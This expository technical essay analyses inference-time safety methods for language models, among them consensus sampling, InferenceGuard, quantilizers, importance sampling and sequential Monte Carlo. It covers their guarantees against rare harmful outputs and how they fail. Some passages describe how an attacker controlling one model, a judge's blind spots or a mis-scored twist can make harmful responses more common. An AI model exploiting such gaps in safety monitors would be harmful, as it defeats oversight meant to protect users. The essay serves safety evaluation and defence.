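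The term matters even in the three-model example. All five rounds fail about 5 percent of the time, and 55 percent of the rejected draws are C. In a quarter of these cases, at least four of the five draws are C, which makes C one of the two finalists. C then wins because model 3 gives it a probability of 0.9 and no model gives A or B more than 0.6. The overall risk is about 1.3 percent, roughly 3,000 times the risk with abstention. The final step favors a response that is very probable under a single model, and an attacker who controls one model can easily make a response that probable.

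The paper reports that its new method raised the "safe rate", the share of requests answered by a safe model, from 12.56 to 77.42 percent on average across its simulated attacks, while abstention fell from 75.75 percent to zero. An unsafe model answered the remaining requests, and their share nearly doubled, from 11.7 to 22.6 percent. Among requests that received an answer, the share answered by a safe model rose from 52 to 77 percent. Whether the new method is an improvement depends on how bad it is to refuse a request. For a catastrophic harm, refusing three requests in four may well be preferable to nearly doubling the number of answers from unsafe models.

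### A safety budget during decoding

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, use only one language model and go back to relying on a judge. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each response a safety budget d. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the system subtracts each cost from the remaining budget, which it tracks as a "safety state":

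zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − costₜ) / γ, starting from z₀ = d

The discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later costs count. With γ = 1, the update is plain subtraction. If the budget runs out, the response receives an infinite penalty. Otherwise, its penalty depends only on how well it performs the task.

By the theorem, if the best rule for choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, it keeps responses within budget "almost surely", meaning with probability one. This is because a rule with any positive probability of exceeding the budget, even one in a trillion, would have an infinite expected penalty.

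The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes that some rule always stays within budget and that the system finds the best such rule exactly. The software only approximates this. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, so a sufficiently rare failure adds almost nothing to the expected penalty. It also samples several blocks of tokens at a time and keeps the best. When it cannot score partial responses directly, a small trained network, the critic, predicts whether a response will finish within budget. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five responses to each training prompt, about 187,000 in all if they used the whole training set. A response that occurs once in a million draws would probably not appear among them.

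In the tests, a response counted as safe if its total cost under a cost model stayed within a budget of 10. InferenceGuard kept 91.04 percent of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which has. About one Alpaca-7B response in eleven therefore went over budget, which shows how far the software can fall short of the theorem. The Beaver-7B-v3 result does not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in 1,000, even if the test covered all 3,400 prompts in the test set. In both the theorem and the tests, a harmful response counts as safe if the cost model fails to recognise it. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

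A budget for each response is at least the right kind of constraint for rare harm, but *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains only the average cost. Its method scores each response as r − λc, where r comes from a reward model, c comes from a cost model and λ is the weight given to harm. To set λ, the method draws 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and searches for the value at which the average cost just meets a chosen limit. The link between λ and the limit is exact for an ideal sampler of whole responses, which best-of-N approximates, but only a heuristic for methods that work token by token.

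For Llama-3.2-3B, a limit of −4 gave λ = 0.605 and an average cost of −4.131. Negative costs indicate harmless text. Tightening the limit to −4.5 raised λ to 17.4, and a limit of −5 could not be met. Even with the limit at −4, nearly 1 percent of responses could have a cost of +10 without pushing the average above the limit, if the rest stayed at −4.131. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling expected cost can miss rare but severe failures.

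### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, an older proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits the damage that selection itself can do. Taylor introduced it as a safer alternative to systems that pick the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by score and picks at random from the top share q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

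Restricting the choice to a share q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. It follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

for any measure of harm that is never negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, which is at most 10 times as costly as its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, which is at most 100 times as costly. The first has the same worst-case multiplier as best-of-10.

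Taylor also showed that no other selection method can offer a better guarantee under the same conditions. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a strategy makes some action much more likely than the base distribution does, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score does not solve this, because the system may still settle on a single action.

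*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee extends from harm to overall performance. If the score can only overstate an action's true value, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus L/q, where L is the average overstatement in the base distribution. This guarantee fails if true values can also exceed the score without limit. A few hidden benefits can then cancel large hidden harms in the average, and a quantilizer may select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. A harmful action is still at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

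Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games in which the score was a poor guide to the real goal. In all three, they beat systems trained to maximise the score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one, and only with q = 0.01. In the one game where the theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation. Those quantilizers were neural networks trained on recorded play, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

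With a language model, an operator can build an approximate quantilizer by drawing many responses and choosing among the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this gains little, because stronger selection weakens the guarantee and takes more computation. A 0.01-quantilizer needs about 100 draws for each response it selects. A commenter on it considers the base distribution the bigger worry, since a model's training data may not be safe. This objection is decisive for rare catastrophic outputs, because even at q = 1, where there is no selection, the bound is no lower than the base model's own risk.

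### From relative bounds to absolute probabilities

The earlier goal was a risk of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per response, or about one harmful response a day for a very large service. Consensus sampling with R = 5 guarantees this if the s safest models have an average risk of at most 8 × 10⁻¹¹. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees it if the base model's risk is at most 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Both conditions are stricter than the goal, and someone would have to establish them separately for the prompts in question. An operator who knew the base model was that safe would not need a quantilizer for safety. Consensus sampling is more useful here because the operator need not know which models are safe.

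InferenceGuard's theorem does give an absolute probability, zero, but it applies to the cost model's score. To derive a probability of harm from it, an operator would need to know how often responses within budget are still harmful. The residual-risk formula for rejection does not give this rate, because InferenceGuard also searches for high-reward responses. Like best-of-N, this search can make a harm more common if responses containing it get high rewards and the cost model fails to detect it.

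Consensus sampling can rule out a response completely if at least s of the models assign it zero probability. The standard formula for next-token probabilities never produces a zero, but many samplers set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero by cutting them off. To prove that a whole class of harm has probability zero, an operator would have to show that, for every response in the class, at least s models each cut off at least one of its tokens. That requires a complete description of the class, including every paraphrase of every dangerous answer.

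## Importance weights and the collapse of effective sample size

Each of these guarantees still requires the operator to establish a very small probability, but the base model almost never produces the responses needed to estimate it. Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution that produces them more often, then reweights the samples to correct for the difference. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but a few samples can carry nearly all the weight.

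An importance weight is a response's target probability divided by its proposal probability. Suppose a proposal has produced these five responses:

| Sample | Proposal probability | Target probability | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 60% |

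To estimate an average under the target, such as the mean length of a response, one averages the five lengths using the shares in the last column. Sample 5 then counts for more than the other four together. The effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on this imbalance:

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²) = 5² / 10.375 ≈ 2.4

The five samples are worth about 2.4 equally weighted ones. If the last weight were 300 instead of 3, they would be worth 1.01.

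Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes neither the shares nor the ESS. We can therefore compute both for the harmful target, P(x)/p, without knowing p. Each harmful response gets the weight P(x) divided by its proposal probability, and each harmless response gets zero. The mean of these weights is an estimate of p.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula for effective sample size (ESS) to a 1992 technical report by Kong. The formula approximates how many draws directly from the target would estimate an average as precisely as the N weighted samples do. *Power-SMC* (2026), which presents a method for drawing reasoning text from language models, calls ESS the standard diagnostic for uneven weights. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) checks ESS at regular intervals during generation. When ESS falls below a set fraction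 of N, the method resamples by copying some partial responses and deleting others.

### The limit for a large sample

Write t(x) for the target probability of a response and q(x) for its proposal probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N² gives

ESS / N = (mean weight)² / (mean squared weight)

As N grows, both means settle at their expected values under the proposal. The expected weight is the sum of q(x) × t(x)/q(x) over all responses, which is the sum of t(x), or 1. The expected squared weight is the sum of q(x) × (t(x)/q(x))², which equals the sum of t(x) × t(x)/q(x). That is the average ratio over draws from the target, or 1 plus the chi-square divergence of the target from the proposal. Therefore

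ESS / N → 1 / (1 + chi-square divergence)

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* gives the same short derivation. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) adds the condition that the expected squared weight is finite.

With the base model as the proposal, the average ratio is 1/(1 − p) for the harmless target and 1/p for the harmful one, so the ESS is about N(1 − p) and Np, respectively. More simply, the ESS is exactly k when k of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, as Agapiou and colleagues point out. Here, k is the number of harmless responses in the sample for the harmless target and the number of harmful responses for the harmful one.

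With 10,000 draws at p = 10⁻⁶, 99 runs in 100 contain no harmful response, so every weight for the harmful target is zero and the formula reduces to zero divided by zero. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, gives a simpler example of the same problem. Values at least five standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution have a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so millions of draws from that distribution yield only a few usable samples. A proposal shaped like the target in that region keeps a large fraction of the N draws usable.

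### A number that is uninformative for suppression

An ESS close to N means that an operator who wants harmless responses wastes hardly any samples, but it provides almost no information about safety. In 10,000 draws, the ESS for the harmless target will almost certainly be 10,000 whether p is one in a million or one in a trillion.

ESS also doesn't reveal a bad judge. In the earlier example, p = 0.0001 and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. If responses the judge passes get weight 1 and the rest get weight 0, the expected ESS in a million draws is 989,906 for a judge that misses 5 percent of harmful responses. It rises to 990,001 for a judge that misses all of them, because that judge rejects fewer responses.

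When the goal is to find or measure harm, a low ESS means a real shortage of useful samples. Liu and colleagues prove that for an estimate of p from N independent draws from a proposal, the variance divided by p² equals the chi-square divergence of the harmful target from the proposal, divided by N. With the base model as the proposal, this is about 1/(N × p). A standard error of 10 percent of p therefore requires an expected ESS of about 100, which takes a hundred million draws at p = 10⁻⁶.

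A better proposal has to be closer to the harmful target. Beh and colleagues prove that the proposal's hit rate, the share of its samples that fall in the harmful set, is at least e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the harmful target from the proposal. If D is 5, the hit rate is at least 0.67 percent. A high hit rate does not guarantee a small D, because a proposal can hit the harmful set on every draw and still produce only one kind of harm.

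### Collapse with length

The importance weight of a whole response is the product of one probability ratio per token, and a proposal that differs from the base model usually differs at many tokens. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that small shifts in token probabilities can therefore leave a few samples dominating the rest. Physicists who use generative models as proposals have the same problem. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) shows how independent proposals degrade as the number of dimensions grows.

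The logarithm of the weight is a sum over tokens. If the terms are roughly independent, their variances add, and the sum tends towards a normal distribution, which makes the weight itself approximately lognormal. For lognormal weights whose logarithm has mean μ and variance σ², the expected weight is exp(μ + σ²/2) and the expected squared weight is exp(2μ + 2σ²). Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives

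ESS / N → exp(−σ²)

Suppose each token adds 0.05 to the variance. That corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.25 or 0.8 per token, a modest mismatch.

| Tokens | Variance of log-weight | ESS / N | Draws per effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8.2% | 12 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.67% | 148 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.0000002% | 485 million |

Drawing from the base model, by contrast, takes 1/p draws per effective sample, however long the response is. At p = 10⁻⁶, the two methods need the same number of draws when the variance reaches 13.8, which happens after about 276 tokens. For longer responses, a proposal with this much noise is worse than plain sampling by the chi-square measure, even if every response it produces is harmful.

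*TeamTR* (2026) measured such a collapse with the model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems. The study updated a team of three agents one at a time and calculated the weights needed to reuse text the team had generated before the updates. The ESS was 42 percent of the sample size after one agent had changed and 18 percent after two, while the largest weight rose from 87 to 312. If the weights were lognormal, these percentages would imply log-weight variances of 0.87 and 1.71, so the second update added about as much variance as the first. But the tail was heavier than lognormal. After one update, 2.1 percent of the weights exceeded 10, compared with about 0.2 percent under a lognormal distribution. Lognormal estimates for language models may therefore understate how common extreme weights are.

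Developers who train models on reweighted samples often avoid the product. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard practice of correcting each token separately, which gives steadier estimates but only approximates the correction for the whole sequence. That approximation may be acceptable for a training update, but it is not adequate for estimating p, which is a property of whole responses.

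### How many samples are enough

In the 200-token example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is σ²/2 = 5, so the rule from Chatterjee and Diaconis gives about e⁵, or 148, samples, far fewer than the 22,000 from the chi-square divergence. The discrepancy arises because the rule's threshold is sharp only when s, the typical fluctuation of the log-weight over draws from the target, is small compared with the divergence. Roughly exp(divergence + s) samples are sufficient, and roughly exp(divergence − s) are necessary. Here s is about 3.2, so the range is about 6 to 3,500 samples.

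Beh and colleagues close this gap by showing that the estimate becomes reliable if and only if the weight of a response drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with the sample size n. In the 200-token example, half of the target's probability lies on responses with weights above 148, and a sample of 148 has about an 11 percent chance of including any of them. Even with 22,000 draws, about 6 percent of the target's probability lies on responses whose weights exceed the sample size. The chi-square figure is therefore the better guide for this example.

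Agapiou and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most 4 × (1 + chi-square divergence) / N for the estimated average of any quantity between −1 and 1. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* proves that substantially fewer than 1 + chi-square divergence samples must fail for some such quantity, but only if the variance of the weights over target draws stays below the square of their mean. Lognormal weights violate this condition once σ² exceeds about 0.69. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that a user who cannot draw enough samples can instead reduce the divergence by tempering, which approaches the target through easier intermediate distributions.

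The best-known results on collapse come from weather forecasting. A particle filter simulates n possible states of a system such as the atmosphere, then weights each by how well it matches new observations. In *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) studied a single round of weighting in systems with d dimensions. For independent, identically distributed components and under some technical conditions, they proved that the largest weight approaches 100 percent of the total if log n grows more slowly than the cube root of d. In the Gaussian case, they argued that collapse occurs whenever log n grows more slowly than d, and proved that the estimates converge when log n grows faster than d. In their simulations, the largest weight moved towards 100 percent of the total as d rose from 10 to 100, even though n rose from 316 to 100,000.

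A follow-up, *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008), states the requirement in terms of a system's effective dimension. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) found that at least 10¹¹ simulated states are needed in a 200-dimensional example where every component is independent and Gaussian and has its own noisy observation. It also shows that the required number grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood, which here is the log-weight, and not with dimension as such.

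The same distinction applies to text. The 200-token response above needs 22,000 draws per effective sample instead of billions because its log-weights vary less. Similarly, Agapiou and colleagues point out that when later coordinates matter little, adding more of them requires almost no extra samples. If a response's first 20 tokens determine whether it will be harmful, a proposal could steer those tokens and match the target closely afterwards, and the remaining tokens would add little variance. If the proposal is slightly wrong at every token, the variance keeps growing with length.

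### When a healthy ESS is misleading

These limits describe the distributions, but a user computes the ESS from a sample. The computed value therefore cannot account for any region where the sample has no points.

Suppose the harmful set has two parts. Region A contains dangerous instructions in plain English, and region B contains the same instructions written as computer code. Each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ under the base model, so their total probability p is one in a million. A red team has trained a proposal on examples from A. It produces A's responses in the same relative proportions as the base model but lands in B only once in a million draws.

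The harmful target gives A a probability of 0.5 and the proposal gives it almost 1, so every sample from A has a weight of about 0.5. A run of 1,000 draws has a 99.9 percent chance of containing nothing from B. In that case all the weights are equal, every response is harmful and the ESS is 1,000, the maximum, but the estimate of p is half the true value. The chi-square formula, which covers both regions, gives an ESS of 0.004.

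If a run of a million draws happens to include one response from B, its weight is 500,000, equal to the total weight of all the others. Drawing that response lowers the ESS from a million to 4, even though it makes the estimate of p correct.

The ESS does not depend on the size of the missing region. If B held 99 percent of the harmful probability, each sample from A would have a weight of 0.01. The weights would still be equal and the ESS still 1,000, but the estimate would be a hundredth of the true value. The mean weight would reveal the problem, since it should be 1, but computing it requires p. Plain sampling from the base model could eventually find B, but it would take the large number of samples that the proposal was meant to avoid.

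Chatterjee and Diaconis use a similar construction to show how their own diagnostic, the expected share of the total weight held by the largest weight, can fail. Their proposal is uniform over a large number of points, and the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until a sample hits that point, no weight stands out. They still expect the diagnostic to work in many natural problems, and it detects trouble in one where the usual estimate of variance fails. In that problem, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from one sample to a million, even at sample sizes where the importance-sampling estimate was badly wrong. They suspect, but have not proved, that self-normalised diagnostics such as ESS can fail in the same way.

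Even without a hidden region, the sample ESS tends to be too high when the mismatch is large. In the 200-token example, 10,000 draws should be worth 0.45 effective samples, but the sample ESS cannot fall below 1. By a rough calculation, it is typically in the tens, because the largest weights are usually absent from the sample. Elvira and colleagues observed this bias in a comparable test, with a standard normal target and a proposal of the same shape shifted by up to three standard deviations. The sample ESS overstated the true ESS at every sample size they tried, and the gap widened with the shift. When they changed the proposal's width instead, it sometimes understated the true ESS, so a low value does not prove that an estimate is bad.

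Their more basic objection is that the formula doesn't depend on what the user wants to estimate. They take a case in which target and proposal are the same normal distribution, so every weight is 1 and the ESS is always N. But the relative error in the estimated probability of an extreme value grows without limit as the value becomes more extreme. A safety test that draws 10,000 responses from the base model has the same problem. Its ESS of 10,000 is meaningful for estimating average quality, but if the probability of a harmful response is p = 10⁻⁶, the test will almost always estimate that probability as zero.

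Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the size of the quantity of interest before applying the formula. For the probability of harm, this means counting only harmful samples, which is how Liu and colleagues define ESS. Yet in their weighted-ensemble experiment, random grouping had the highest ESS, 4,085, even though only 0.1 percent of its 14,336 samples were harmful, so that figure cannot have counted harmful samples alone. In most runs of the 10,000-response test, the amended formula would correctly give an ESS of zero. It would not help with region B, since every sample from A is already harmful.

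The formula also does not measure whether the samples differ from one another. Standard resampling makes all the weights equal, so it resets the ESS to N even if all N samples are copies of a single response.

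## Sequential Monte Carlo and the number of particles it needs

The weight of a whole response is the product of hundreds of token ratios, so a few responses end up with nearly all the total weight. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) weights responses as they are generated. It keeps N partial responses, called particles, and at intervals drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights, so that later computation goes to beginnings that still matter for the target. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) divides this loop into three operations: extend, reweight and resample.

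The weights come from a twist, a function that scores a partial response by how likely its completion is to meet the target. Let v again be the probability that a partial response ends in harm. The perfect twist is v for the harmful target and 1 − v for the harmless one. Nobody can compute v exactly, so real systems use an approximation, often a process reward model, a network trained to score partial responses. The last step needs no approximation, because the judge can score the finished response.

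### Four particles over three steps

Suppose the base model gives three-token responses to a prompt, about half of them harmful, and the operator wants to sample from the harmless target. The twist of the empty response is 0.5. At each step, the sampler extends every particle by one token drawn from the base model. The particle's weight is the twist after the token divided by the twist before it. The sampler then draws four particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

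| Step | Particle | Twist before | Twist after | Weight | Share of weight | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 40% | 2 |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 1 |
| 1 | C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 30% | 1 |
| 1 | D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | A1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | A2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 17% | 1 |
| 2 | B1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 17% | 0 |
| 2 | C1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 33% | 1 |
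| 3 | A1a | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 25% | |
| 3 | A1b | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 25% | |
| 3 | A2a | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 50% | |
| 3 | C1a | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | |

A1 and A2 are the two copies of A after each has drawn its own second token. At the third step, the judge finds C1a harmful and gives it a weight of zero, and the sampler delivers one of the other three according to their shares. All three start with A's first token. D also had some harmless completions, but no later step could reach them once the sampler dropped D.

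### Lost ancestry

Long responses make this much worse. Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler (2013), in *Path storage in the particle filter*, proved that the most recent common ancestor of all N particles is on average at most a constant times N log N steps back, however long the run. Their proof assumes that the weights stay between fixed limits and that the sampler draws each copy independently at every step. Particles come to share ancestors even when their weights are equal. The process is then the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, in which the common ancestor is about 2N generations back. For 32 particles that is about 60 tokens, so at the end of a 1,000-token response all 32 would typically share about the first 940.

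Practical systems slow the loss by resampling only when the effective sample size falls, and by spreading the copies more evenly than independent draws would. Even so, *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* found that 32 particles yielded an average of only 13.0 distinct responses on a set of mathematics problems. Under the common "systematic" scheme with N particles, a particle whose share w of the total weight is below the average of 1/N disappears with probability 1 − Nw. If there are 32 particles, one with 0.1 percent of the weight has a 97 percent chance of disappearing. The paper instead uses Chopthin, a resampler that Gandy and Lau published in 2016, which lets low-weight particles survive more often and carries unequal weights forward. This raised the average to 15.2 distinct responses.

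Deleting low-weight particles does damage mainly because early scores are unreliable. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that process reward models consistently rate partial solutions above their true chance of ending correctly, and that this overconfidence concentrates the particles on a few paths too soon. They flattened the weights whenever diversity ran low, and the accuracy of a small Qwen model on 128 mathematics problems rose from 60 to 66 percent. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes another remedy, which applies random accept-or-reject moves to the copied particles so that they differ again.

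### An exact estimate and an inexact output

SMC also estimates the normalising constant, which is 1 − p for the harmless target and p for the harmful one. The estimate is the starting twist multiplied by the average weight at each step. In the example, the average weights are 1, 0.75 and 1.25, so the estimate is 0.5 × 1 × 0.75 × 1.25, or about 0.47.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the normalising constant. This holds for any number of particles and however poor the twist, provided that the last step uses the true score and the twist never gives zero to a beginning that could still succeed. Golowich and colleagues give a short proof. Each twist value that multiplies a particle's weight at one step divides it at the next, so the intermediate twist values cancel and only the final score remains.

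An unbiased estimate can still be useless. For example, if p is one in a million and the twist is the same for every beginning, 32 particles almost always give an estimate of zero.

The delivered responses do not follow the target distribution exactly either. They would if each run counted in proportion to its estimate, but a user receives one response from one run, regardless of its estimate. Golowich and colleagues show that the resulting total variation error is at most half the estimate's average relative deviation from the true constant, so the error is small when the estimate varies little between runs.

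### How many particles suffice

In March 2026 Golowich and colleagues turned this into a bound on the number of particles:

error ≤ √(T² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / N)

- The error is the total variation distance between the distribution of delivered responses and the target.
- T is the number of steps, which is the length in tokens if the sampler resamples at every token.
- C_act, the action-level coverage, caps the factor by which the target raises the probability of any next token above the base model's.
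- C_χ² caps the chi-square divergence, at every step, of the target's distribution over partial responses from the one that the twist implies. It is zero for a perfect twist.

For a response of 1,000 tokens with C_act = 2 and a perfect twist, the bound requires 2 × 10⁸ particles for an error of 0.1 and 2 × 10¹⁸ for an error of one in a million. The second figure applies to suppression at p = 10⁻⁶, because the base model is already within p of the harmless target. Generating that many particles for one response would take as many tokens as two million years of ChatGPT traffic at the rate reported in 2025, assuming 1,000 tokens per message.

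A C_act of 2 is also optimistic for the harmful target, because it means that no token can more than double v. A one-in-a-million harm would then need at least 20 tokens to become certain. If one token can raise v from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, C_act is at least 1,000 and both particle counts grow at least 500-fold. Resampling after blocks of tokens reduces T, but the factors by which tokens raise v multiply within a block, so C_act can grow much faster than T² shrinks.

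### Why a perfect twist is not enough

Some of the particles are needed because of how SMC itself works. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which every token is 0 or 1, the base model picks either with equal probability, and the target picks 1 two-thirds of the time. A particle that draws a 1 gets twice the weight of one that draws a 0. But the sampler divides the weights by their total, so drawing a 1 increases a particle's share less when many others have also drawn a 1. With N particles, the output has too few 1s, by about 0.15/N per token. Over T tokens the shortfall is about 0.15 × T/N, while the number of 1s under the target has a standard deviation of about 0.47 × √T. SMC therefore needs at least on the order of √T particles to keep the shortfall from dominating this normal variation.

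In this case, 1,000 tokens require about 40 particles for an error of 0.1 and four million for an error of one in a million. Both are far below the numbers the general bound gives. In general, the upper bound on the error falls as 1/√N and this lower bound as 1/N, and nobody has closed the gap between them.

Reweighting each next-token probability by the twist avoids the unnecessary particles, and with a perfect twist it makes even a single particle exact. Golowich and colleagues use this reweighting in a variant called SMC-RS. It picks a particle at random, extends it by one token, and keeps the result with a probability proportional to the twist after the token divided by the twist before it. It repeats this until it has N new particles. No particle's acceptance depends on the others. The error bound becomes the square root of the chi-square divergence, summed over all steps and divided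 by √N, and it is zero when the twist is perfect. If the divergence is 10⁻⁶ at each of 1,000 steps, 100 particles reduce the bound to 0.1, but reducing it to one in a million takes 10¹² particles.

An imperfect twist creates an obstacle that no such rearrangement removes. SMC and SMC-RS are both myopic, meaning that they choose which particles to keep without using the twist's scores for later steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that, for long enough responses, no myopic method can succeed in every case with fewer than log T / (4 log log T) particles, even if C_act is 2 and the twist is within a factor of about 20 of the truth everywhere. In their hard cases, the twist shows which token was right only after a delay, when a single particle already contains one choice. Several particles can cover different choices, so the proof nests short delays inside longer ones until there are too few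 particles to cover them all.

At 1,000 tokens the formula gives less than one particle, so it sets no practical constraint, but it does show that no fixed number of particles is enough for all lengths. Evidence of harm may also arrive late, since an early choice of topic or ingredient may look innocent until much later in the text. Giannone and colleagues let each particle generate one further step, score it, and discard it before resampling, which helps only when the evidence appears within that step.

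### A bound based on step-by-step errors

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the twist differently. A perfect twist equals its own average after one more token. Their Bellman error ε is the largest factor, minus one, by which an actual twist departs from this at any partial response. If the twist also never changes by more than a factor L in one step, the following number of particles is enough for a total variation error of δ:

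N = L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

The table compares the results for 1,000 tokens, with C_act and L both equal to 2.

| Result | Error 0.1 | Error 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| General bound, perfect twist | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Bellman-error bound, perfect twist | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Bellman-error bound, ε = 0.001 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| The case with tokens 0 and 1, worked out | 40 | 4 × 10⁶ |

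Zhu and Lu's requirement grows with 1/δ instead of 1/δ², which means far fewer particles when the allowed error δ is small. But ε must be tiny at every partial response, whereas Golowich and colleagues need it to be small only on average. An ε of 0.01 multiplies the particle count by about 10²⁶. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because Zhu and Lu also prove that in the worst case any sampler's running time grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). Their limit L also rules out a twist that can drop to zero, so the theorem does not cover a judge that vetoes finished responses.

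They also analyse a sampler that generates guided responses in sequence and accepts or rejects each by comparison with the last. When ε is around 1/T or less, its running time grows only with log(1/δ), but the responses can't be generated in parallel.

### What the experiments measured

To test their theory, Golowich and colleagues needed a target they could sample directly, so they used the small model Qwen3-0.6B with two different prompts. Its output under one prompt was the base distribution, and its output under the other was the target. This setup makes the perfect twist easy to compute.

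In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same story, and the researchers distorted the twist towards 50 other styles, such as a news article. The distortion shrank to zero by the last of 64 tokens. With 32 particles, less accurate twists produced larger sampling errors (correlation 0.81). A second experiment used a perfect twist and varied the target, and the error grew with the target's distance from the base model. SMC also outperformed both best-of-N and importance sampling without resampling, and it improved as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128.

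The error measure was a difference in average token log-probabilities, estimated from 200 runs per case. This measures style reasonably well, but it would not reveal a change in the frequency of a one-in-a-million response.

The theory predicted results less well on mathematics problems. SMC with 32 particles did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems in a standard benchmark. But when the researchers took ten of the problems and varied how sharply the reward model separated good from bad partial solutions, accuracy was often higher when the divergence from the target was larger. They suspect that a sharper twist removes wrong attempts more effectively but also loses some valid solutions. That loss does not matter to a solver that needs only one correct answer. Similarly, a red team that wants a single harmful example can tolerate a twist that misses most kinds of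 harm. But the same loss is the main failure for anyone who wants to cover or measure the harmful set.

### A hard final check

The huge particle counts are mostly irrelevant to suppression. The bounds show that these counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. If the judge scores finished responses as 0 or 1, a flagged response has zero weight, so SMC cannot return it for any N. If the judge flags all N responses, the operator can refuse or start again. Some rules can be checked earlier. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (2026) uses scores for which a zero on a partial text implies a zero on every completion, so the sampler can discard that particle immediately.

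Suppose the twist is 1 for every unfinished response, and the operator refuses when all N particles fail. The total variation error for the harmless target is then at most p for any number of particles, by the link between the error and the estimate. Restarting a single particle until it passes is ordinary rejection sampling, which has no error. The general bound does not reflect this because one step of its proof replaces the variance of the weights with their mean square. When harm is rare, nearly every weight is close to 1, so the variance is almost zero while the mean square is about 1.

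The final check doesn't catch harmful responses that the judge misses, and SMC can make these more common. Suppose such a response begins with a token that has a probability of one in a million, and the twist wrongly scores that beginning a million times higher than any other. With 32 particles, one draws the token in about 32 runs per million. At the next resampling, copies of that particle replace all the others, so no alternative remains when the twist's scores return to normal a few tokens later. SMC then produces the response 32 times as often as the base model does.

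Best-of-32 has the same worst case for a single error, but in SMC the error can happen more than once in the same response. If the response needs two unlikely tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, and the twist scores both too highly, the two amplifications multiply. The response then appears in about one in a thousand runs instead of one in a million.

### Errors that more particles do not remove

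Chi-square divergence is very sensitive to the tail, and a few badly scored beginnings can make it infinite. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a version of their bound that separates these beginnings from the rest. For any number M of at least 1,

error ≤ T × √(M × C_act / N) + the sum over all steps of the underweighted share

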